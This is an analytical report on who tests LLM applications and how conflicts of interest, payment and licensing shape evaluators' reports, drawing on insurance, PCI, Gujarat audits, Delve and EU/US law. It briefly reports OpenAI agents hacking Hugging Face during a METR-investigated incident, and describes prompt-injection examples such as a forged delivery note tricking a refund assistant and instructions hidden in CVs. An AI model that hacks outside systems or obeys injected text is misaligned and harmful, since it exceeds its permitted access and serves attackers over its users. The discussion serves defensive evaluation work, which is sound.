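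Some failures would cost the insurers nothing, because certified companies don't have to buy the insurance. Policies also have limits, which the newsletter puts at up to $50 million. Insurance is a poor check on the society domain, which covers help with cyberattacks and with biological or nuclear weapons, because the worst of those harms are probably too large for private insurers to cover. Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements in this domain and in the safety domain.

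An insurer can price risk accurately without certifying strictly, because it can make money on a risky agent by charging a higher premium. This weakens Dattani's argument that AIUC has every incentive to keep its standards high because its revenue depends on accurate prices. The insurer can use the test results to set the premium, but a buyer who sees only the certificate can't tell a safe agent from a risky one with expensive insurance.

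So the reply is strongest for losses that are frequent, quickly noticed and insured. It would be more convincing if most certified companies bought the cover and if the insurers, whose own money is at stake, repeated some of AIUC's tests. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes requiring developers of the most advanced models to carry liability insurance, so that insurers put their own capital behind risk assessments. But many insurers currently prefer not to cover AI risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that US state commissioners approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies.

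### When a vendor or model developer buys the tester

A testing firm can also acquire a conflict of interest when another company buys it. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024 and F5 bought CalypsoAI in 2025, though the newsletter's profile of AIUC names both firms as examples of independent red teaming companies. Both buyers sell products that protect AI applications, as do Zscaler, the new owner of SPLX, and Check Point, the new owner of Lakera. Cisco also contributes to AIUC-1, a standard that calls for the kinds of tests and filters Cisco sells.

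These purchases make commercial sense because a vendor can use attack results to find what its filter misses, and a customer who has just read a list of successful injections is easy to persuade to buy a filter.

OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a different problem, because OpenAI makes the models that many applications run on. Promptfoo is best known for open-source software that developers use to test LLM applications and compare models. If the retailer used it to choose between an OpenAI model and a rival's, OpenAI would have a financial interest in the result. It could influence that result without falsifying anything, for example by updating the attacks that work on rival models sooner than those that work on its own.

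An evaluator's ownership could also affect which component it blames for a failure. When a forged note results in a refund, the evaluator can attribute the failure to the model, which accepted the note as genuine, or to the refund tool, which issued the refund without checking. Both explanations are true, but an evaluator owned by the model's developer has a reason to emphasise the tool, and one owned by a rival has a reason to emphasise the model.

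There is no public evidence that any of these owners has skewed a test. Open-source software offers some protection, since anyone can read the attacks and the scoring rules, or keep using an old version. A service that the vendor runs on its own computers is harder to inspect. The retailer could rerun a sample of the attacks with a tool from a company that sells neither models nor filters.

### Payment cards and government cloud services

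Older security schemes have faced the same conflict. Companies that handle payment cards have to meet the industry's data security standard, PCI DSS, and many hire a Qualified Security Assessor to check that they do. The PCI Security Standards Council, which the big card companies founded, writes the standard and approves the assessors. Many of those assessors also sell security products.

The council bans an assessor from assessing a company that it controls or has invested in, or that controls it. An assessor may sell products to a client, but its report must disclose any security products the client uses that the assessor makes or manages. An assessor that recommends its own product as a fix must also mention alternatives on the market, and it must keep the staff who carry out assessments free of conflicts of interest. The council relies on disclosure and separation of staff instead of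 a waiting period between a sale and an assessment.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has traditionally been stricter about advice. Its accredited assessors may help cloud companies prepare for approval, but a firm that has advised on a service can't then act as that service's independent assessor, even if it discloses the advice. Cloud companies commonly hire one firm to help them prepare and another to assess the result, which costs more but prevents firms from assessing their own advice.

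Under rules like FedRAMP's, AIUC could help a company close its gaps or test the agent afterwards, but not both. Under rules like the card industry's, it could do both if it disclosed this in the report. That disclosure, like AEF-1's, would help a bank's security team more than a shopper, who sees only a badge on a website.

Neither scheme is headed by a body with a role close to AIUC's. The PCI council writes a standard and approves assessors, as AIUC does, but it doesn't test the shops or insure them. Dattani cites PCI as an example of how to let others run the tests while keeping standards high. He says AIUC has kept its tests in-house so far because it is very hard to know whether someone else ran them rigorously. That difficulty applies equally to AIUC's own tests, which its clients and their customers have to take largely on trust.

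### The case for buying both from one firm

Buying other services from the evaluator has advantages. The testers who forged the delivery note already know why it worked, while a new consultant would have to learn that from the report. The testers also know which fixes have failed elsewhere.

Dattani makes a similar point about standards. AIUC learned which requirements were unclear and which risks were missing by applying AIUC-1 to real products, and it can fix both in the next quarterly release. A committee that never tests an agent would learn this more slowly.

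Speed and cost matter most to small companies. The newsletter argues that specialist red teaming firms hand over a list of flaws and leave the client to fix them, persuade its customers' security and legal teams, and work out who pays if something goes wrong. AIUC offers to handle all of this in one programme. A start-up with three employees may not have the time or money to hire a consultant, a tester, an auditor and an insurance broker separately. If the alternative is no test, a test by an evaluator with a conflict of interest is probably better.

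These advantages go mostly to the company that pays, but much of the risk of bias falls on people who rely on the result. A retailer that wants to find and fix flaws before launch loses little by hiring one firm for everything, since it sees the evidence and suffers the consequences of a bad fix. An insurer or business customer that knows only that the assistant passed has more reason to want a second firm to do the final test. That firm wouldn't need to repeat all the work. It could spend two or three days testing the highest-risk functions, such as refunds, with attacks the first firm hasn't seen.

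## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

If the retailer brings in a second firm for the final test, it will normally choose and pay that firm too. Both firms know that a client who dislikes a report can hire someone else next year. Some of the best evidence on how this affects reports comes from pollution audits of factories in western India.

### The Gujarat trial

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required factories that could pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit. The factory hires and pays an audit firm, which visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends its report to the factory and the state regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe a two-year experiment they ran with the regulator on 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around Ahmedabad and Surat.

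The existing system had several safeguards. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, had to renew it every two years, and could lose it for filing false reports. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the measurements they reported.

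The researchers randomly chose about half the plants for a new system with four parts:

1. **Assignment.** Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers picked at random.
2. **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
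4. **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000. The average stayed the same.

Near the end, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with what was coming out of the chimneys and pipes.

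| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| How much more often auditors reported a legal reading than back-checks found one, all pollutants | 29 percentage points | 5 percentage points |

Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of dust readings as above the limit, while the back-checks found 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one, so honest firms replacing dishonest ones can't explain the change.

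About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the comparison plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The drop was mainly in water pollution and among the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues think this reflects how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. The pollution result is less secure than the reporting result, because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group had a large effect on the average. With the top 1% of readings capped, the reduction shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations.

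The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from central payment, because the researchers introduced the changes as a package. They argue that the parts depend on each other, because a plant could bribe a centrally paid auditor if nobody checked the readings, and a back-checked auditor would still gain from a reputation for leniency if plants could choose whom to hire. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, just when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. This suggests that the pay may have helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing.

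So the trial is strong evidence that reports become unreliable when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor and hardly anyone checks the work, but much weaker evidence that changing only who pays would help.

### Credit ratings

Credit ratings allow a more direct look at the effect of payment, because some agencies charge the company that issues a bond and others charge investors. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, who compared the ratings that one agency of each kind gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, a pattern that different rating methods alone probably would not explain.

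They also cite Griffin and Tang (2011), who studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations (securities backed by bundles of debt). The agency's internal surveillance team judged these securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team did, and the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so an evaluator's internal arrangements may matter as well as who pays it. Neither study was an experiment, and other differences between the agencies or teams could explain part of the results.

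Security evaluation could easily copy a 2008 agreement between New York's attorney general and credit rating agencies, which required issuers to pay for ratings up front. If the retailer paid its evaluator in full before the test, it couldn't withhold the fee because of a severe finding, though it could still give next year's contract to someone else.

### What carries over to LLM applications

Payment by the client is a serious problem when a report is meant to persuade outsiders, but a small one when a private test is meant to guide repairs. A factory in Gujarat wanted a document for the regulator, and an accurate one could only cause trouble. A lenient report would cost money to a retailer that wants to find the forged delivery note before fraudsters do. But if the same retailer needs a clean report to show an insurer, its interests are much closer to the factory's.

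Low prices are a warning sign in both markets. Many pairs in Singapore's pilot spent 50 to 100 hours on a test. A firm that charges less than the cost of a few days of skilled work probably plans to just run a scanner, even if it describes the service differently.

Back-checks are harder to use in LLM security testing because two honest testers can find quite different flaws in the same assistant, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney in the same week should get similar numbers. So a second team that finds something new hasn't shown that the first team lied or was lazy. But it can rerun a sample of the recorded attacks to see whether the results match the report, and check the logs to see whether the testers made as many attempts as they claimed.

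Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012), in which a monitor's employer secretly changes the thing being monitored to see whether the monitor reports it. Someone could put the refund assistant's old, flawed refund tool back into the test copy without telling the testers. A firm that missed the flaw would have to explain why, but finding it would prove only that the firm can find flaws of that kind.

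Even occasional checks could deter false reports. If a firm falsified five reports and each had a 20% chance of a back-check, the chance that at least one would be checked is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%.

At an assumed $10,000 per back-check, checking one test in five would add $2,000 to the average cost of a test.

Random assignment would need to be adapted for LLM applications. Most of the factories were in one industry and needed the same measurements, but a firm that is good at attacking text chatbots may be poor at testing an agent that reads photographs. A scheme could pick at random among firms with the right skills. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where it takes time to learn a client's business.

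The penalties may be the hardest part to reproduce. The dirtiest factories cleaned up because the regulator could cut off their electricity. If nobody acts on a bad report about a chatbot, better incentives for evaluators would make reports more accurate but might not make chatbots safer.

### The allegations against Delve

A dispute that became public in March 2026 raises similar questions in software compliance. The dispute involves Delve, a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 reports, which are accountants' reports on a company's controls, and for other certifications. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, Delve had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation. The publication describes Delve's accusers, who call themselves DeepDelver, as a group of anonymous former customers.

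DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the company Delve gave customers ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never happened, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself. Audit firms then allegedly signed the reports without properly checking them. The group says it relied on its members' experience as customers and on a spreadsheet of client reports that Delve had left open to the public.

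IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the analysis of those reports, in which 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports had nearly identical boilerplate with the same grammatical errors. All 259 of the Type II reports, which cover how controls worked over a period, had word-for-word identical conclusions, including a sentence with a missing word. The accusers also allege that some conclusions were written before the period they covered had ended.

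Accountants' opinions normally follow standard wording, so the similarity is less damning than it sounds. A shared typo suggests a shared template, but an auditor could use a template and still do the tests. The allegation about timing is much more serious, because nobody can honestly conclude that a control worked for six months before the six months are over.

The sale DeepDelver describes also resembles the Gujarat case. According to the post, Delve first quoted $15,000 for SOC 2, then dropped to $6,000 when the customer mentioned a competitor, and added ISO 27001 certification and a 200-hour penetration test. Even if the whole $6,000 had paid for the penetration test, the rate would have been $30 an hour. DeepDelver also writes that the company's public security page listed a penetration test although only a vulnerability scan had taken place.

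Delve denies the allegations. It says that it doesn't fake evidence or sign audit reports, and that independent, licensed audit firms collect the evidence and issue the reports. It also says its templates follow industry standards. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reports that in an April video the founders called the posts part of a "coordinated smear campaign" that relied on fabricated claims and data taken out of context. The newspaper also reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve, which one founder described as "parting ways".

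The dispute is mainly about whether the auditors did their own tests and reached their own conclusions. Their signatures don't settle this, because an auditor can sign a report that someone else wrote. Delve has offered customers a free re-audit by an independent firm. Results from many of these re-audits would be better evidence than either side's statements, although Delve would introduce the auditors and pay for their work.

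Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*, an article for companies that rely on SOC 2 reports, describes the situation as unfolding, so the allegations should be treated as unproven. Y Combinator decided to part with Delve, but that doesn't establish what the auditors did.

### Auditors who depend on a software company

Accountants' worries about this kind of arrangement extend well beyond one company. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* explains that most companies selling SOC 2 software aren't accounting firms and so can't issue the reports themselves. Some refer clients to accountants or build networks of accounting firms, often small ones. Their marketing may promise results within weeks or even hours, and some of it alludes to thousands of reports a year.

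An auditor risks more by upsetting the software company, which could stop sending it clients, than by upsetting one retailer. DeepDelver claims that more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months went through two audit firms. If that is right, those firms may have had more to lose by upsetting Delve than by upsetting any company they audited. The pressure to please the software company would be the same even if clients paid the auditor directly.

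The accountants interviewed by the Journal of Accountancy warn that an auditor's independence is open to question if it accepts an unrealistic deadline, or if the software company promises clients a favourable outcome. Terry O'Brien of Schellman describes reports that are identical except for the client's logo. These accountants work for established firms that are losing business to faster and cheaper rivals, so they have a commercial reason to complain. They accept that the software is useful, because it can pull evidence directly from a client's systems so staff don't have to collect dozens of screenshots. The software companies reply that they make SOC 2 more accessible and efficient.

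The same thing could happen with tests of LLM applications. A company that sells an agent platform might recommend a tester to everyone who builds on it. A retailer using the platform would see the tester as independent, with no financial tie to the retailer, and might never ask where the tester gets its customers.

### Other ways to pay

Each way of paying for an evaluation removes one bias and introduces another.

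| Who pays | Bias it removes | Bias it introduces |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluated company | Pressure from an outside payer to exaggerate flaws | Leniency, to win the next contract |
| A relying party, such as a business customer | The wish to please the evaluated company | Severity that helps the payer bargain, and neglect of risks to everyone else |
| A pooled fund that assigns evaluators | Leniency to attract clients | Deference to whoever runs the fund, and minimal effort if nobody checks the work |
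| Philanthropic donors | Dependence on the industry's money | A focus on the donors' concerns, and perhaps on findings that attract donations |
| An insurer | Indifference to what happens after the report | Neglect of harm that the policy doesn't cover |

Relying parties may also fail to buy a test that would benefit them as a group. Suppose that testing a chatbot supplier costs $30,000 and would save each of ten business customers $5,000. Together they would gain $20,000 by paying for the test, but none would do so alone, and each would prefer to read a report that somebody else had bought. A large customer may find the cost worthwhile on its own, like the retailer that hired Kroll to help test a chatbot another company was building.

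A pooled fund solves this by collecting money from many companies. The money can still come from the companies under evaluation, as long as none of them can pick its evaluator or withhold the fee. But if a trade association runs the fund, it might prefer evaluators who are lenient with the whole industry. The Gujarat trial doesn't show how to fund evaluations permanently, because the researchers raised the money for the study themselves.

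An insurer that pays for tests itself has more reason to want accurate results than AIUC does, because AIUC's partner insurers bear the losses. But the insurer's interests change over time. Before it sells a policy, a severe report can justify a higher premium. After a claim, it gains if an evaluator finds that the retailer broke the policy's conditions. The retailer should be wary of an evaluator that both tests the application before the sale and investigates claims for the same insurer.

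Funding evaluators through donations avoids most of these problems, but donors are unlikely to pay for a test of a refund assistant. Donors who worry about AI mostly want to know about the largest risks, so donations suit evaluators such as METR.

### What METR's refusal of payment changes

METR is funded mainly by donations, including grants from foundations and money from the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It has taken no funding from AI companies. METR's founder, Barnes, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI developers, within limits, but METR now refuses gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. It still accepts a significant amount of free access to those companies' models.

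In August 2026 METR published a report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment, which METR describes as its standard policy. METR also says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments.

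The refusal means that OpenAI couldn't use a fee to encourage a milder report, but it still had other kinds of control. Greenblatt (2026), the contractor from Redwood, notes that OpenAI set the period in scope, 7 to 13 July. This excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI could also redact the report, though METR said that, except where the text noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

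In 2025, METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested whether someone could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses. METR (2025) disclosed that it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI had to review and approve its post. OpenAI's guidelines also determined which recommendations were in scope. An evaluator can therefore need the company's permission to publish even if it takes no money, and a retailer that pays for its whole evaluation could still give up any right to block the report.

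## What do laws and public schemes require?

No general law in the European Union or the United States requires the retailer to have an outsider evaluate its refund assistant, so it can settle terms like these by contract. Some other applications do need an outside evaluation.

| Application | Is an outside evaluation compulsory? |
|---|---|
| The refund assistant | No, though a customer or insurer might insist on one |
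| An assistant that ranks job applicants in the EU | No. From 2 December 2027 its provider has to assess it, but can do so alone |
| The same assistant, used to fill jobs in New York City | Yes, if it weighs heavily enough in decisions, but the yearly audit covers bias, not security |
| A system that identifies people by their faces in the EU | Yes, from 2 December 2027, unless the provider has fully applied official standards |
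| An application that is part of a medical device in the EU | Usually, except for the lowest-risk devices |
| A chatbot that supports a critical function at a large EU bank | Possibly, because such banks have to undergo regular attack tests that may include it |

In a September 2026 report on two new California laws, CIO Dive says companies may currently seek out independent testing. For most suppliers of LLM applications, the pressure to get tested comes from customers. If a bank refuses to buy a chatbot without a recent test report, the supplier needs a test even if the law doesn't require one.

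### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for applications apply to high-risk systems. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, but not AI that decides on shop refunds. If the retailer built a second assistant to read CVs and rank applicants for jobs in its European shops, that assistant would be high-risk. The retailer would be its provider, the company that has to show that the assistant meets the Act's requirements.

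Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. Robustness means coping with errors and unexpected inputs, and cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change what the system does or produces. The article lists several attacks to guard against, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the general duty covers an applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to get a higher rank. The article sets no pass mark, so the retailer has to decide how many doctored CVs to test and how many successful attacks it can tolerate.

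Most providers of high-risk systems can assess themselves through a procedure called internal control. The retailer would check its own quality management system, compare its technical documents with the Act's requirements, confirm that it built the assistant as documented, and sign a declaration of conformity. It could also hire a firm to attack the assistant and use the report as evidence, but the procedure doesn't require this.

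Some biometric systems need a notified body, an outside assessor that a national authority has approved. A provider that has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards, which count as evidence of compliance, can choose between internal control and a notified body. Without those standards or an official substitute, it has to use a notified body. AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices, follows the assessment route for that product. The European Commission's *Article 43* page summarises the biometric rule but carries a notice that its text predates a 2026 amendment to the article. A company whose system is a borderline case should therefore read the amended law.

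Notified bodies must be independent of the provider, of anyone else with an economic interest in the system, and of the provider's competitors. They can't help design, market or use the systems they assess, or sell consultancy that might compromise their judgement. The rule on competitors addresses a gap that Bak-Coleman found in AEF-1. But providers can generally choose which notified body to hire.

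None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. According to National Law Review, it moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the CV assistant, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for AI in regulated products moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reason was that the standards and the notified bodies weren't ready.

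### Who may attack a bank?

EU financial law regulates security testers more closely. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, supervisors select important financial firms that must undergo threat-led penetration testing at least every three years. The testers study who is likely to attack the firm and imitate those attackers on its live systems. The tests concentrate on critical functions, so they could include a chatbot that moves customers' money but would probably leave out one that only gives branch opening hours.

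Testers need a good reputation and proven expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming. They must also be certified by an accreditation body or follow a formal code of conduct. An independent party must check how they manage the risks of the test, and they need professional indemnity insurance because a careless test on live systems could stop payments.

A firm can use its own staff as testers if its supervisor approves and is satisfied that they have enough resources and no conflicts of interest. Outsiders must still supply the threat intelligence and carry out every third test. The largest banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must use outside testers.

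These conditions don't require any knowledge of AI. A team excellent at breaking into bank networks could meet all of them without ever having tested an LLM by planting an instruction in a document. A bank with an LLM application in scope would have to ask about that experience separately.

### New York City's hiring law

New York City has tried to define an independent auditor in law. Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tools have had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

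The city's rules define an independent auditor as a person or group capable of objective and impartial judgement on everything within the audit's scope. Three kinds of tie disqualify an auditor:

- involvement, now or in the past, in using, developing or distributing the tool
- employment by the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit
- a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

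This definition excludes a consultant who helped to build the CV assistant and a tester who owns shares in the retailer. It doesn't exclude a tester who starts work for the retailer the week after the audit ends, or a firm that hopes to win next year's audit. It also doesn't require the tester to have any qualifications. The main calculation divides one group's selection rate by another's, so a tool that selects 30% of women and 40% of men has a ratio of 0.75. An employer can publish a poor ratio and keep using the tool, because the law sets no minimum.

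For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students check 391 employers, and they found published audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt or is ignoring the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) concludes that the law appears too narrow to have meaningfully changed what employers do.

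Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners for *Auditing Work* (2024). Even with a statutory definition in place, the interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor, and auditors had trouble getting the data they needed from employers and vendors.

Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the state comptroller reported that the city department responsible for the law had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. So few employers published an audit that there is little evidence of whether the definition keeps out biased auditors, but the results suggest that a careful definition achieves little if employers can exempt themselves and nobody checks.

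### Rules for the largest developers

Most of the newer rules concern developers of the most advanced models. Signatories to the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) commit to using qualified, independent external evaluators for models that could cause large-scale harm. They can skip this if a model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early and find no qualified evaluator. The second exception suggests that the drafters expected a shortage of qualified evaluators.

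In the United States, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by an independent board committee, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord creates no legal duties, appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method.

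Illinois has gone further and will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit concerned with catastrophic risks from 2028. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from documenting risk management to showing that it works. Auditors must be competent and financially independent of frontier companies, but the law names no authority to decide who qualifies.

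Several bills in Congress would add such an authority. They use the term "independent verification organisation" (IVO) for a licensed or officially recognised body of experts that checks AI systems against stated requirements. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares these bills with the state laws. Under the FRONTIER Act, IVOs licensed through the Department of Commerce would assess very large developers every six months. An earlier discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except over wilful misconduct. That might attract more evaluators, but it would give them one less reason to be careful.

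Politico reported in October 2026 on a draft bill that Anthropic had shown to lawmakers. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of a listed catastrophe would have 72 hours to report it. The government could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

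### Which US measures would reach application evaluators?

A firm that tests only applications like the refund assistant could ignore most of these measures.

| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Who has to undergo an evaluation | Effect on the retailer's testing firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted | Nobody | It could apply for official designation as an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Enacted; registration compulsory from 2029 | Nobody | It would have to register before selling certain compliance audits |
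| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted as a pilot | Nobody | It could seek one of up to five places |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced | Nobody | It could apply for a voluntary licence |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted; audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | None |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced | Very large frontier developers | None directly |
| Anthropic's draft | Private draft | The largest developers | None directly |

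California's AB 1405 would have the most immediate effect on such a firm. From 1 January 2029, nobody can offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. Its companion law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines the term as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs in order to comply with state law. That definition probably covers a review of whether the assistant's controls meet California's privacy law, but not an attack test that helps the retailer stop refund fraud, even if the same firm does both.

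Registered auditors can't seek, negotiate for or accept a job with the client during the audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). That would rule out the job talks that one of METR's evaluators had with Anthropic, if the work counted as a covered audit. A stricter earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the client for 12 months after the audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law instead prohibits any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of the law's reporting and independence rules.

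SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. The law sets no deadline for evaluators to obtain a designation, although Kalkar and colleagues describe that date as one. A company chooses the IVO that assesses it and can pay it a market rate, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. If the company is later sued over harm from its AI, an audit against a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. Some companies may therefore buy an audit that no law requires.

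Federal law could still override state rules. According to MLex (2026), the FRONTIER Act would override new state requirements on third-party audits of frontier developers. Anthropic's draft bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Neither proposal seems aimed at firms that test LLM applications such as shopping chatbots.

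Kalkar and colleagues object to this focus on frontier models because the same model can draft emails or screen job applicants, and perhaps only the second use justifies an outside evaluation. They would tie each finding to a specific version of a service and the setting where it is used. Even a perfect audit of the model the retailer rents would have missed the flaw in the retailer's refund tool.

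### Should governments license evaluators?

Supporters of licensing argue that clients can't tell from outside whether an evaluation firm is equipped for the work. Shea Brown, founder of the audit firm BABL AI, makes this argument in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* and would build accreditation before any other part of the field's infrastructure. Fathom adds that many evaluators have commercial relationships with companies they might assess, and that the field lacks shared definitions of independence and conflict of interest.

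Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, similarly argues that the White House accord doesn't define who qualifies as an evaluator or what independence requires, so two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She proposes minimum qualifications for evaluators, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and independent review of evaluators' work, with accreditation where appropriate.

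Kalkar and colleagues describe how evaluators might be officially designated. Each designation would cover particular kinds of task, so a firm approved to evaluate AI tutors wouldn't automatically be allowed to test a company's cybersecurity. Firms would take proficiency tests, disguised as ordinary jobs where possible. An oversight body would inspect random, high-stakes and disputed evaluations, and could withdraw a firm's designation. Designated firms couldn't sell advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate.

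Most of these supporters have something to gain. Desai is chief executive of Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as her article discloses. Fathom sponsored SB 813, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*. Brown testified in favour of AB 1405, and BABL AI publicly supported it. Kalkar and one other member of her team work for the evaluation company Humane Intelligence. Their complaint about buyers is believable because Help Net Security reported much the same from the buyers' side. Their interests are a better reason to doubt the remedy than the complaint, since licensing can protect established firms from new competitors.

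The Business Software Alliance (2025), which opposed an earlier version of AB 1405, also has an interest in the outcome, since its members include Microsoft, Salesforce and OpenAI. It argued that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, a robust framework for auditors' conduct and sufficient resources, and it preferred impact assessments, which companies can do themselves. These are good arguments against making audits compulsory, which another California bill then proposed to do. They are weaker against a register of auditors, because a register can come with some of the rules on conduct that the Alliance said were missing. OpenAI later backed both California laws.

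The EU's postponement shows that capacity is short. Singapore has a programme to accredit testing firms, which Kalkar and colleagues overlook when they make the stronger claim that neither the criteria nor the institutions to accredit AI evaluators exist. But one new programme can't establish that accredited testers find more flaws.

Licensing could also give the regulated companies too much influence. SB 813 requires working groups on standards that include engineers from competing AI companies, who know the systems but could steer the criteria towards tests their employers already pass. Evaluators and developers often share a professional background. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that this could produce a "monoculture" in how they think about risk, and a licensing exam written by the same people could make that worse.

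A licence would raise the price of each test more for small evaluators than for large ones. Suppose getting and keeping a licence costs $50,000 a year. A firm that carries out 500 tests a year would need to add $100 to the price of each, while a specialist that carries out ten would need to add $5,000. Some of the best attackers work alone or in small teams, so a costly licence could exclude the people a retailer wants to hire. Desai accepts that assurance has to remain affordable for smaller developers, and Kalkar and colleagues would require less paperwork from small evaluators.

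The Gujarat trial also gives reason to doubt that licensing would prevent false reports, because the auditors who filed them there already held official certificates. For ordinary LLM applications, a cheap public register that discloses evaluators' ties and accepts complaints seems a better first step than a full licence. Licensing is easier to justify where the law requires a test and a failure could hurt many people, as at a large bank. Either system would need someone with the budget and authority to repeat a sample of the tests.

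## How can a buyer judge an evaluator and its report?

Outside Singapore, the retailer is unlikely to find an official list of accredited testing firms, so it has to judge them itself. OWASP (2026) published *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* in February to help buyers do this. The guide covers both consultancies and automated tools.

### OWASP's criteria for vendors

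The guide divides AI products into simple and advanced systems. Simple systems include chatbots, internal assistants and RAG applications. Advanced systems call tools, combine several agents, or use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way to connect a model to outside tools and data.

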